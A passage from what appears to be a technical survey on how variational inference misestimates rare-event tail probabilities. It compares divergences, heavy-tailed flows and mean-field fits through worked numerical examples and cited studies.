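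| P(next load above 100) | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| P(rate above 3) | $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |

Forward KL still makes the probability of a load above 100 about 2,000 times too low, compared with about 4,200 times for reverse KL. It also raises the probability of a rate above 3 from 20 to 28 times the true value. Loads above 100 come mostly from rates near 0.09, about seven standard deviations below the centre of the fit. Forward KL averages the log density ratio over the whole posterior, and rates near 0.09 have too little posterior mass to affect that average.

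Widening the fit by hand doesn't solve the problem either. With the mean held fixed, matching the probability of a load above 100 requires a variance of about 0.187, which makes the probability of a rate above 3 about 550 times too high. The chi-squared objective doesn't help here because it is infinite for every normal fit to the log rate.

### A posterior with a small second peak

Mass-covering objectives have a clearer advantage when the posterior has more than one peak. Suppose that 99.9% of the posterior is a standard normal distribution and the other 0.1% is a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1. The event is a value above 8, which has a probability of $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly all of it from the small peak. These are the results for normal fits, by direct calculation:

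| Objective | Fitted mean | Fitted variance | P(value above 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | about 0 | about 1 | about $6 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| Forward KL | 0.01 | 1.10 | $1.3 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 4.9 | $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |

The reverse KL fit misses the second peak, which adds only 0.001 nats to the divergence. The forward KL fit matches the target's mean and variance exactly, but a peak with 0.1% of the mass barely changes them, so the fit's estimate of the tail probability is too low by a factor of about 76 billion. The chi-squared fit's estimate is within a factor of 3.5, but only because the fit is far too wide, and it overestimates the probability of a value below $-8$ by a factor of about $10^{11}$.

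For a rare event, the order of the divergence can matter more than whether it is mass-covering. But an optimiser has to find the chi-squared fit using draws from the current approximation. If it starts from the reverse KL solution, only about one draw in $10^{15}$ will be above 8. Until such a draw occurs, the gradient estimate will not include the large penalty for missing the second peak. Starting from a much wider distribution would solve this in one dimension, but not in a model with a hundred parameters.

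### Why these objectives are hard to minimise

Even an unbiased gradient estimate can be too noisy to use. Geffner and Domke (2020) analyse the estimate's signal-to-noise ratio in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, defining it as the squared length of the true gradient divided by the average squared length of the estimate. When the posterior and the approximation are both products of independent distributions, the ratio for reverse KL doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. For any other alpha divergence, each additional dimension in which the two distributions differ multiplies the ratio by a factor below 1.

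In one worked example, the posterior is a standard normal in 128 dimensions, the approximation has twice the correct standard deviation, and $\alpha = 0.4$. The gradient estimate has a signal-to-noise ratio of $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$, compared with 1/3 for reverse KL. Matching the reverse KL ratio would take about four billion draws per gradient step.

At higher orders, the gradient estimate also has infinite variance when the approximation is too narrow. At order 2, this happens if the approximation's variance is at most three-quarters of the posterior's in any one dimension. The estimate is therefore unreliable for narrow approximations, which are the ones that most need correcting.

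In their experiments with normal distributions, reverse KL converged in about 30 steps in any dimension. In 128 dimensions, the optimiser made almost no progress in 1,000 steps at any other order $\alpha$ they tried, even with 10,000 draws per step. A logistic regression with 14 parameters needed at least 1,000 draws per step at $\alpha = 0.3$, and with about 40 parameters the optimisation made very little progress.

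Biased gradients are less noisy, but they tend to move the fit toward the reverse KL solution. Geffner and Domke (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*, fitted a normal distribution with one shared variance to a normal target whose variances rise from about 0.2 to 10 across its dimensions. In 10 dimensions, 100 draws per step recovered the forward KL solution almost exactly. In higher dimensions the result moved toward the reverse KL solution, and they judged that preventing this would take impractically many draws. In 100 or more dimensions, the two largest weights made up almost all of the total.

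This bias is serious for tail probabilities. In 1,000 dimensions, the forward KL solution has a variance of 5.1 and the reverse KL solution 2.5. An event five standard deviations from the mean in one dimension of the forward KL fit is about 500,000 times less probable under the reverse KL fit. A similar bias appeared in logistic regression with 120 parameters, where the fitted means were right but the variances stayed close to the reverse KL values even with 1,000 draws per step.

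Geffner and Domke find it appealing that the failed fits still minimise something reasonable. This is a problem for a safety estimate, because an analyst who chooses forward KL to avoid a narrow fit may get one anyway, with no error message.

### Density-ratio tails in higher dimensions

*Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (Dhaka, Catalina and colleagues, 2021) explains these failures through the distribution of the density ratio $w$ over draws from the approximation. If $w$ has a power-law tail with shape $k$, then $w^\alpha$ has a tail with shape $\alpha k$. When the shape is above 0.7, sample averages can remain far too low even with a million draws. The number of draws needed for a reliable average of $w$ grows like $\exp(k/(1-k)^2)$, which is about 2,400 at $k = 0.7$ and about $10^{39}$ at $k = 0.9$.

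A wide approximation keeps the ratio bounded but still has the problem in high dimensions. If the posterior is a standard normal in 50 dimensions and the approximation doubles every variance, the ratio can reach $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. Most draws from the posterior are about 7 units from the centre, while most from the approximation are about 10 units from it, so the two sets hardly overlap.

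The experiments gave the mass-covering objectives an advantage by using 200 draws per step for them, compared with 10 for reverse KL, and by starting their fits from the reverse KL solution. The chi-squared objective still failed to converge at around 10 dimensions, and the main comparisons omit it. In a regression with 2 to 50 parameters, for most step sizes, forward KL with a normalizing flow (a flexible distribution made by passing a simple random variable through a learned invertible map) converged only in two dimensions.

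They then compared the objectives on standard data sets. The table shows the log likelihood of held-out data, where higher is better, for approximations that treat the parameters as independent. The MCMC column is for reference.

| Data set | Parameters | MCMC | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 5 | −71.1 | −71.2 | −110 |
| arK | 7 | −32.4 | −34.3 | −35.2 |
| nes1996 | 11 | −412.9 | −412.8 | −2,140.5 |
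| diamonds | 26 | 22.1 | −2.6 | −3,196.6 |
| radon | 90 | −234.4 | −353.0 | −377.4 |

Dhaka and colleagues recommend reverse KL except for easy problems with few parameters, where they consider mass-covering divergences effective. This table doesn't support the exception, since reverse KL also has the higher score with five and seven parameters. They judged the fits by means, covariances and held-out likelihood, none of which tests a rare event. Their results are good evidence that reverse KL is easier to minimise, but not that the resulting fit has accurate tails.

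The evidence for chi-squared also doesn't test the far tail. Dieng and colleagues report lower classification errors than reverse KL on four data sets, but every difference is smaller than the standard deviation of their method's error. They also found more accurate posterior variances in a model of basketball shots, which is relevant to the width of a fit.

### Adapting the weights to the tail

Wang, Liu and Liu try to keep the mass-covering behaviour without the unstable weights. Their starting point is that an alpha divergence is finite only when its order is below the tail index of the density ratio. For two normal distributions with the same mean, where the approximation has the smaller variance, the index is

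$$\alpha_* = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 - \sigma_q^2}.$$

The index changes as the fit changes and is hard to estimate, so no fixed order is safe throughout the optimisation.

Wang and colleagues replace the weight $w^\alpha$ with one based on rank. At each step, their algorithm sorts the draws by density ratio, gives the largest a weight of 1, the second largest 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, then divides each weight by the total. With 100 draws, the largest ratio always receives 19% of the weight. The theory requires weights that fall slightly more slowly, but Wang and colleagues found that the 1/rank weights worked best in practice.

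The method located the peaks of ten-dimensional targets with ten peaks better than fixed-order objectives did, but all the methods did about equally well in two dimensions. When compared with reverse KL and $\alpha = 0.5$ on Bayesian neural networks, it had the best average test log likelihood on seven of ten regression data sets.

Ranking stabilises the gradient by discarding information that matters for a rare event. A draw that ranks first gets the same weight whether the posterior density there is ten times the approximation's or a million times. The method is also still limited to regions that the approximation reaches. Dhaka and colleagues found it less stable than reverse KL in their main experiments, although with correlated normal targets it was fairly robust and behaved much like reverse KL in higher dimensions.

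### Recent methods

Most newer work improves the gradient estimates. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, minimize forward KL for amortized inference, in which a neural network maps any data set to an approximate posterior. A popular earlier method weights draws from the current approximation, which can make the fit increasingly concentrated. McNamara et al. instead move a set of draws gradually from an easier distribution to the posterior, and their gradient estimates become unbiased as the number of iterations grows.

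*Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) avoids weights by averaging forward KL over simulated data sets. The analyst draws parameters from the prior and then data from the model, so the parameters are an exact draw from the posterior for that simulated data set. This gives unbiased gradients. But the objective measures average accuracy over all the data sets the model could produce, so the fit may be poor for the analyst's own data set.

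*Stepwise Variational Inference with Vine Copulas* (2026) notes that the standard estimator of Li and Turner's Rényi bound is biased at every order except 0 and 1, though it works well empirically. Some gains in coverage have little to do with the divergence. *Bures-Wasserstein Importance-Weighted Evidence Lower Bound* (2026) reports better coverage with an objective that averages several density ratios before taking the logarithm, and attributes the gain to a more effective optimisation method rather than to a forward KL objective.

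Score-based methods replace the divergence with a comparison of gradients of the log density. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) develops one for neural networks, and mentions difficulty in detecting a missing peak as a drawback of reverse KL. Comparing gradients may not solve this problem, because removing an event's probability from the approximation and rescaling the rest leaves the gradient of the log density unchanged outside the event. If the comparison averages over draws from the approximation, the removal adds nothing to the measured discrepancy.

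Small tail probabilities would still be hard to estimate with a forward KL fit to exact posterior draws. A million draws contain about one instance of a one-in-a-million event, which is too few to estimate its probability by counting. With so few draws in the far tail, the fit there depends almost entirely on the shape of the approximating family.

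## Choosing a variational family whose tails are heavy enough

If the approximating family contains no distribution with the right tail, the fit will be inaccurate in the far tail whichever divergence is minimized. Normalizing flows are far more flexible than normal distributions, but most of them transform normal noise with maps that can't stretch it enough to produce a heavy tail. The usual remedies are to start from heavier-tailed noise or to add a final layer that stretches the tail. Both require the analyst to find out how heavy the tail should be, which is hard when almost no draws land there.

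### Light and heavy tails

*Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev et al., 2020) defines a random variable $Z$ as heavy-tailed if $E[e^{\lambda Z}]$ is infinite for every $\lambda > 0$, and light-tailed otherwise. This definition covers the right tail, and applying it to $-Z$ covers the left. Normal and exponential variables are light-tailed, while Student-t and lognormal variables are heavy-tailed.

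A map $T$ is Lipschitz if it never stretches the distance between two points by more than some fixed factor $L$. Jaini and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz map of a light-tailed variable is light-tailed. When both tails of $Z$ are light, the proof is short. The Lipschitz condition gives $|T(Z)| \le |T(0)| + L|Z|$, and therefore

$$E\left[e^{\lambda |T(Z)|}\right] \le e^{\lambda |T(0)|}\, E\left[e^{\lambda L |Z|}\right].$$

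Because $Z$ has light tails, $E[e^{c|Z|}]$ is finite for some $c > 0$. Choosing $\lambda = c/L$ makes the right-hand side finite, so $T(Z)$ has light tails too. The argument also works in several dimensions, with vector lengths in place of absolute values.

This result applies to many common flows. Real-NVP, MAF and Glow use layers that multiply each variable by a scale and add a shift, both of which a neural network computes from other variables. If the scale is bounded and the shift is Lipschitz, the output grows at most linearly with the input, which is the only property the proof requires. Some of these designs originally used an unbounded exponential scale, which can produce heavier tails. Jaini and colleagues found that this made training unstable on heavy-tailed data, and note that implementations use bounded functions instead.

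Liang, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2022), in *Fat-Tailed Variational Inference with Anisotropic Tail Adaptive Flows*, list other architectures that are always Lipschitz. These include neural spline flows, which apply a flexible curve inside an interval $[-B, B]$ and leave values outside it unchanged. As *Lévy-Flow Models* (2026) points out, the tail outside the interval then has exactly the shape of the base distribution (the noise that the flow transforms). With normal noise and $B = 5$, a single spline layer in one dimension gives values above 5 a probability of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, whatever the posterior is. Liang and colleagues also report that Pyro, Stan and PyMC, three widely used packages for Bayesian modelling, all used a normal base by default.

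### How large the error can be

Suppose that a parameter's posterior is a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The parameter then exceeds 103 with probability $10^{-6}$. Now take a flow with a normal base, a mean of zero and a Lipschitz constant of 10. A standard result on Gaussian concentration limits its estimate of the same probability to

$$e^{-103^2/(2 \times 10^2)} \approx 9 \times 10^{-24},$$

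however many dimensions the base has. The estimate is too low by a factor of at least $10^{17}$.

A larger Lipschitz constant helps only up to a point. In one dimension, the increasing map that turns a standard normal variable into the posterior has slope $\varphi(z)/f(T(z))$ at $z$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $f$ is the posterior density. For the t-distribution, direct calculation gives these slopes:

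| Tail probability | Normal quantile | Student-t quantile | Slope needed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 3.09 | 10.2 | 12 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4.75 | 103 | 170 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 6.00 | 1,033 | 2,100 |

Each time the event becomes a thousand times rarer, the slope has to grow more than tenfold. A flow could in principle be steep enough to match the one-in-a-million event, but training is unlikely to make it that steep because almost no draws land there.

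Jaini and colleagues tested this by training Real-NVP, with a normal base and bounded scales, on draws from a two-dimensional t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. They summarised each tail by a coefficient $\gamma$, where the value exceeded with probability $p$ grows like $p^{-\gamma}$. They estimated $\gamma$ as 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for the normal base. The estimate for the trained flow was also 0.15, whether it had two, three or five blocks of layers.

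A map that is not Lipschitz may still fail to produce a heavy enough tail. Liang and colleagues prove that no polynomial map can turn a normal variable into one with a power-law tail, whose probability falls like $x^{-\alpha}$ for tail index $\alpha$. Jaini and colleagues nevertheless found that a flow built from polynomials learned the heavy tail in their experiment. The two results are compatible because a polynomial can match a power law over a limited range. For example, the cube of a standard normal variable exceeds 107 with probability $10^{-6}$, and a t-distributed variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 103 with the same probability. But the cube exceeds 1,033 with probability $2.5 \times 10^{-24}$, whereas the t-distributed variable does so with probability $10^{-9}$.

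### When both tails are light

A fit can fail in the same way even when the posterior has no heavy tail. In the running example, the posterior density of the log rate $y$ has a lower tail that falls exponentially, like $e^{10y}$, while the normal fit falls roughly like $e^{-5y^2}$. Both tails are light by the definition, but the density ratio grows without limit, which is why the Rényi divergence was infinite.

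The log rate needs a family with exponential tails, such as the logistic distribution, which looks much like a normal distribution near the centre. A Student-t distribution would not solve the problem, because the reverse KL divergence contains the average of $10e^y$ under the approximation, which is infinite for every t-distribution. The logistic distribution with the lowest reverse KL divergence has centre $-0.050$ and scale 0.173. The table compares it with the normal fit by direct calculation.

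| Quantity | Exact | Normal fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL divergence | 0 | 0.0083 | 0.028 |
| P(next load above 20) | $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| P(next load above 100) | $3.9 \times 10^{-11}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| P(rate above 3) | $7.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ |

The logistic fit overestimates the probability of a load above 20 by only 11%. Its estimate for a load above 100 is 44 times too high, but this error is smaller than the normal fit's and in the safer direction. The logistic fit does worse for a rate above 3, because the posterior's upper tail is much lighter than exponential.

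The larger benefit of the logistic fit is a guaranteed upper bound on every probability. The posterior density is never more than 1.42 times the logistic density, so no event can be more than 1.42 times as probable as the fit estimates. The normalising constant is unknown, and using the ELBO in its place raises the factor to 1.46. This proves that a load above 100 has a probability below $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$, whereas the density ratio of the normal fit gave no bound.

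An analyst who compared the two families by ELBO would pick the normal one, because its divergence is less than a third as large. The analyst therefore has to choose the family based on what they know about the posterior's tail.

### Heavy-tailed base distributions

For a posterior with power-law tails, the simplest fix is to replace the normal base with one that has heavier tails. Jaini and colleagues propose tail-adaptive flows, which use a Student-t base and learn its degrees of freedom along with the map. In the experiment where Real-NVP failed, this raised the fitted tail coefficient from 0.15 to 0.80, while the target's was 0.81.

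However, the match is between two rough estimates. The coefficient of a t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom tends to 0.5 in the far tail, and that of a normal distribution tends to 0. The value exceeded with probability $10^{-6}$ is about 32 times the value exceeded with probability $10^{-3}$ if the coefficient is 0.5, and about 270 times if it is 0.81.

These flows share one number of degrees of freedom across all parameters, and Liang and colleagues show why this is a problem. They define a separate tail index for each direction and call a distribution tail-isotropic if these indices are all equal. They prove that if the base is tail-isotropic with a non-integer index, and the map and its inverse are both Lipschitz, then the output is tail-isotropic with the same index, so the map can rescale the tail but not change its power.

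Many ordinary posteriors are not tail-isotropic. In Bayesian linear regression with the standard conjugate priors, the noise variance has a power-law tail, while each coefficient is normally distributed given the variance. A normal base makes both tails too light, and a shared t base gives both the same power law. Liang and colleagues' anisotropic tail-adaptive flows (ATAF) therefore give each coordinate of the base its own degrees of freedom.

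Even when a flow starts with a separate tail index for each coordinate, its layers can remove the differences. Han, Hwang and Chang (2025), in *Stick-Breaking Mixture Normalizing Flows with Component-Wise Tail Adaptation for Variational Inference*, prove that when a Lipschitz layer combines coordinates with different power-law tails, the output takes the heaviest tail among the inputs that drive its growth. Flows often shuffle or mix coordinates between layers to make the family more flexible, and this spreads the heaviest tail to the other coordinates. In a test with one normal variable and one with a tail index of 3, anisotropic tail-adaptive flows (ATAF) started from nearly the right degrees of freedom but still made the normal variable's upper tail too heavy and underestimated the 99.9% quantile of the heavy-tailed variable.

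Liang and colleagues compared the three kinds of base on real data. The first two rows below show estimates of the log marginal likelihood for Bayesian models, with a long MCMC run for reference. The last two rows show average log likelihoods for flows fitted directly to data. Higher is better in every row.

| Problem | Normal base | Shared t base | Separate t bases | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
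| Diamond prices | 2,969.7 | 2,973.9 | 2,976.8 | 3,724.6 |
| Eight schools (test coaching) | −53.3 | −52.5 | −51.0 | −47.8 |
| Daily stock returns | −5.018 | −4.703 | −4.699 | – |
| Medical insurance claims | −1.883 | −1.659 | −1.603 | – |

Heavier-tailed bases clearly helped with the returns and the claims, and separate tail indices added a little for the claims. The Bayesian results are less persuasive. The differences for the eight schools are within the standard errors, and for the diamonds all three flows are more than 700 units below the MCMC value. The ELBO for the diamonds was highest with the normal base. None of these scores measures a small tail probability.

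Choosing a base with very heavy tails to be safe can make the upper bound on a tail probability too loose to be useful. Suppose the posterior is standard normal and the approximation is a standard t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The ratio of the posterior density to the approximate density never exceeds 1.17, so 1.17 times the approximation's probability is a valid upper bound for every event. But the approximation puts the probability of a value above 5 at 0.0077, about 27,000 times the true value, so the analyst could not use the bound to show that the true probability is below one in a million.

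### Adding the heavy tail in the last layer

Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, object to heavy-tailed bases for a different reason. A flow passes its noise through neural networks, and neural networks train badly on inputs with extreme values. They demonstrated this with a regression in which the output is one of the inputs plus standard normal noise, so a perfect network has a mean squared error of 1. With 100 inputs and ReLU networks, the median error was 1.15 when the inputs were t-distributed with 30 degrees of freedom, 1.60 with 2 degrees of freedom, and 336 with 1 degree of freedom.

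Their alternative, the tail transform flow, keeps the normal base and an ordinary flow, then applies a non-Lipschitz function to each output $z$:

$$R(z) = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\operatorname{sign}(z)}{\lambda}\left[u^{-\lambda} - 1\right], \qquad u = \operatorname{erfc}\left(|z|/\sqrt{2}\right).$$

Here $u$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is further from zero than $z$. When $z$ is normal, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and raising it to the power $-\lambda$ produces a generalized Pareto tail with shape $\lambda$ and tail index $1/\lambda$. The upper and lower tails can have different values of $\lambda$. With $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1/3$, $z = 4.75$ becomes about 235. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the output tail becomes exponential, which is the right lower tail for the log rate in the running example.

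They tested this for variational inference on an artificial target with 50 variables. Forty-nine were independent and t-distributed, and the last was normal and centred on one of the others. The table shows the effective sample size per draw after reweighting the fit's draws to represent the target, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the tail | Tail index | 1 degree of freedom | 2 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
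| Student-t base | learned | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Student-t base | set to the truth | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Final layer | learned | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Final layer | set to the truth | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The final layer was much better for very heavy tails, and knowing the correct tail index improved it further. On up to 300 stock return series, where the true indices are unknown, the best method first estimated the indices from the data, then held them fixed while training the rest of the flow.

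Hickling and Prangle report difficulty improving variational inference on real examples. Their method gave major gains only for very heavy tails, with fewer than about 2 degrees of freedom, which they found to be rare in real posteriors. Lighter power-law tails can still matter for rare events. If a posterior has 3 degrees of freedom, a normal base vastly underestimates its tail at the one-in-a-million level, but events that rare barely affect the effective sample size.

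### Log transforms and diffusion models

An analyst can also keep a standard flow and transform the data. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) replaces each heavy-tailed variable $x$ with $\operatorname{sign}(x)\log(1+|x|)$, trains the flow on the transformed data, and applies the inverse transform to the flow's draws. The transform turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, so the values in the training data are far less extreme. On a benchmark with up to 100 dimensions, the method beat specialised alternatives on measures that included extreme quantiles, and it was the only one with no severe divergences in 2,880 runs.

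Keeping the exponential step outside the learned flow only partly avoids the Lipschitz limit, contrary to Pachebat's argument. If the learned flow is Lipschitz with a normal base, its tails on the log scale are no heavier than a normal distribution's, so the final draws have tails like a lognormal's. These are heavy by the definition but lighter than any power law. In the running example, the posterior for the average load, $1/\lambda$, has a power-law tail of index 10, but the variational fit gives it a lognormal tail. The transform can therefore do well at the quantiles in a benchmark and still fail further into the tail.

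Diffusion models generate draws by removing noise in many small learned steps. *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (2026) observes that when every step is Lipschitz, the final draw is a Lipschitz function of all the noise the sampler uses, so the same limit applies. Several groups have responded by replacing the normal noise with heavy-tailed noise.

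Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, find that heavy tails do not reliably improve diffusion models. In their error bounds for the two models they analyse, the heavy-tailed model starts closer to the right distribution, with a starting error that shrinks exponentially in the number of steps, but its training error grows in proportion to that number. The better start comes from how quickly the model's noising process removes the influence of the data, not from its heavy tails. The bounds are on total variation, so they can't establish how accurately either model estimates a small probability.

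Cherkaoui and colleagues compared models with normal and heavy-tailed noise on two 150-dimensional targets with power-law tails, using 25,000 training examples. The models with normal noise sometimes matched extreme quantiles, such as the 99.99% quantile, better than the heavy-tailed models. One heavy-tailed model had nearly the same tail accuracy when they set all its network's parameters to zero, so its accuracy came from the noise rather than from learning. On one-dimensional data on wildfire sizes, both heavy-tailed models did learn a useful tail from the same number of examples. Cherkaoui and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the scarcity of observations in the tail.

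*Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions* (2026) proves that flows can learn heavy tails under conditions on the target and the class of flows. It builds on earlier work that proves convergence to the best member of a class. If every flow in the class is a Lipschitz map of normal noise, the best member still has light tails, so the proof doesn't remove this obstacle.

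### Learning how heavy the tail is

A variational fit has one advantage over a model trained on data. The analyst can calculate the posterior density, up to its unknown constant, at any point, including points that no draw would ever reach. Han and colleagues use this to estimate the tail index before fitting the tail. They draw distances from a t-distribution with few degrees of freedom, so that many are very large, and evaluate the log density at those distances along a chosen direction. If the density falls like $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$ at distance $r$, then for two distant points

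$$\alpha \approx -\frac{\log p(r_2) - \log p(r_1)}{\log r_2 - \log r_1} - 1 .$$

The unknown constant cancels. The estimator averages this quantity over many pairs of points. Han and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true index if the density eventually decreases steadily in that direction. For a light tail, the estimate grows without limit, which indicates that no heavy tail is needed in that direction.

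In the running example, the density of the average load $m = 1/\lambda$ is proportional to $m^{-11}e^{-10/m}$. Evaluating it at 100 and 1,000 gives a tail index of 9.96, compared with the true value of 10. Estimating the index from posterior draws would take an enormous number of them, because the posterior probability of an average load above even 10 is only $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$.

Han and colleagues pass the estimated indices to a version of Hickling and Prangle's final layer. In the test where ATAF had trouble, they estimated an index of 3.08 for a true value of 3. An error of this size has little effect. If the fit gives the right tail probability at one threshold, its estimate at a threshold ten times higher is too low by a factor of $10^{0.08}$, or about 1.2. With an index too high by 1, that estimate would be too low by a factor of 10.

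They also fitted a model of extreme wind speeds at four Korean weather stations. For one seasonal effect, the 99% interval from MCMC ran from −11.2 to −0.3. Their method gave −11.9 to −0.3, while a flow with a normal base gave −5.9 to −0.3 and missed about half of the lower tail's range. MCMC took 11.9 hours and their method about five minutes. The heavy tail comes from the prior, a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Very negative values of the effect have almost no influence on the model's predictions, so the data can't rule them out and the posterior keeps the prior's tail. An analyst can sometimes find the tail index by reasoning about the model like this, without simulation.

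These results extend only to the outer 0.5% of each tail. The index describes only the tail's limiting behavior, and the posterior may be far from that limit at the probabilities that matter. In the running example, estimating the index from the density at average loads of 2 and 5 gives 6.7 instead of 10, even though the probabilities of exceeding those loads are only 3% and 0.005%. The method also examines one direction at a time. Han and colleagues use the coordinate axes, so they could miss a tail that is heavy only along some combination of parameters.

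## Estimating joint rare events when the approximation assumes independence

Harm often requires several quantities to be extreme together. A mean-field approximation treats parameters, or blocks of parameters, as independent, so it computes the probability of such an event as the product of the separate probabilities. If the parameters are positively correlated, this product can be thousands of times too low even when each separate probability is right. A mean-field fit that minimises reverse KL usually makes the separate probabilities too low as well. The same fit can overestimate other tail probabilities, such as the probability that two parameters differ greatly.

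### Two correlated parameters

Suppose the posterior for two parameters is bivariate normal, with means 0, variances 1 and correlation 0.9. The event is that both parameters exceed 3.72, which each does with probability $10^{-4}$. If the parameters were independent, the event would have probability $10^{-8}$.

The true probability takes one numerical integral. If the first parameter equals $x$, the second is normal with mean $0.9x$ and variance $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so

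$$P(\text{both} > 3.72) = \int_{3.72}^{\infty} \varphi(x)\, \Phi\left(\frac{0.9x - 3.72}{\sqrt{0.19}}\right) dx \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-5}.$$

When one parameter exceeds 3.72, the other does too about 36% of the time. Multiplying the two correct marginal probabilities therefore gives a joint probability about 3,600 times too low.

The reverse KL fit is much worse. For a normal posterior with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the fit has the correct means, and the part of the divergence that depends on its variances $\psi_i$ is

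$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \left[\psi_i\, (\Sigma^{-1})_{ii} - \log \psi_i\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\psi_i = 1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$, which is the variance that parameter $i$ would have if all the others were known. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) proves that this fitted variance is never larger than the true variance, and that at least one fitted variance is too small whenever the parameters are correlated. In the example, both variances shrink from 1 to 0.19, so both standard deviations shrink to 0.44. A value of 3.72 is then 8.5 fitted standard deviations from the mean.

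The table compares the exact probabilities with those from two mean-field approximations. One has the correct variances and is also the forward KL fit, and the other is the reverse KL fit.

| Event | Exact | Correct variances | Reverse KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parameter above 3.72 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| Both above 3.72 | $3.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{-35}$ |
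| At least one above 3.72 | $1.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| Sum above 7.25 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-32}$ |
| Difference above 1.66 | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.12 | 0.0035 |

The last two rows show that whether a mean-field fit is too narrow or too wide depends on the event. The reverse KL fit gives the sum and the difference the same variance, 0.38. The true variance is 3.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference, because positively correlated parameters tend to move together. The fit therefore overestimates the probability of a large difference by a factor of 35 at the $10^{-4}$ level and about 280 at the $10^{-6}$ level.

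The sign of the correlation also matters. With a correlation of $-0.9$, the probability that both parameters exceed 3.72 is below $10^{-61}$, so the estimate of $10^{-8}$ that assumes independence is far too high.

The probability that both events happen is at most the smaller of their separate probabilities, so an analyst who trusts those probabilities can bound it without knowing anything about the dependence. Here the bound is $10^{-4}$, less than three times the true value. The bound fails if the separate probabilities come from the reverse KL fit, because those are too low.

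### Changing the divergence, the dimension or the amount of data

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that no mean-field approximation to correlated parameters can get more than one of these right:

- the variance of each parameter
- the precision of each parameter, meaning the diagonal of the inverse covariance matrix
- the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the overall volume of the distribution.

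For normal distributions, forward KL matches the variances and reverse KL matches the precisions. Some alpha divergence of order between 0 and 1 matches the determinant. Reverse KL provably always gives smaller variances than alpha divergences of order between 0 and 1, which in turn give smaller variances than forward KL. Score-based divergences compare gradients of the log density. Averaging this comparison over the approximation gives variances below those of reverse KL, sometimes zero, while averaging it over the posterior gives variances above those of forward KL, sometimes infinite.

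In the two-parameter example, the fitted variances are 0.105 and 1.81 for the two score-based divergences, 0.19 for reverse KL, 0.44 for the alpha divergence of order 1/2, and 1 for forward KL. Even the largest variance, 1.81, makes the joint probability 4.5 times too low, and it makes each separate tail probability 29 times too high. A variance of 2.2 would give the right joint probability but make each separate probability 60 times too high.

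Fitted variances can be much too small even when the divergence per parameter is small. Margossian and Saul consider many parameters with the same correlation $\varepsilon$ between every pair. As the number of parameters grows, the reverse KL divergence per parameter goes to zero, but every fitted variance approaches $1-\varepsilon$ times the true one. With 100 parameters and a correlation of 0.9, the divergence is 0.029 nats per parameter by direct calculation, and the fitted variances are about a tenth of the correct size.

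More data doesn't remove the problem either. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, show that in regular models the centre of a mean-field fit closely matches the maximum-likelihood estimate in large samples, but the spread is still too small. The posterior narrows as data accumulate, but its correlations generally converge to non-zero values, so the fitted standard deviations stay too small by the same factor. Han and Yang also find that the spread is understated more in models with latent variables (unobserved quantities attached to each observation), because the fit treats these variables as independent of the parameters.

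These exact results hold for normal posteriors or large samples. For several non-normal posteriors, Margossian and Saul found that some fitted variances were too large, although the fits were too narrow on average.

### Predictions that are too uncertain

A prediction usually depends on a combination of parameters, so a fit that underestimates the parameters' variances can still produce predictions that are too uncertain. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for Bayesian linear regression with a normal prior that has the same variance in every direction.

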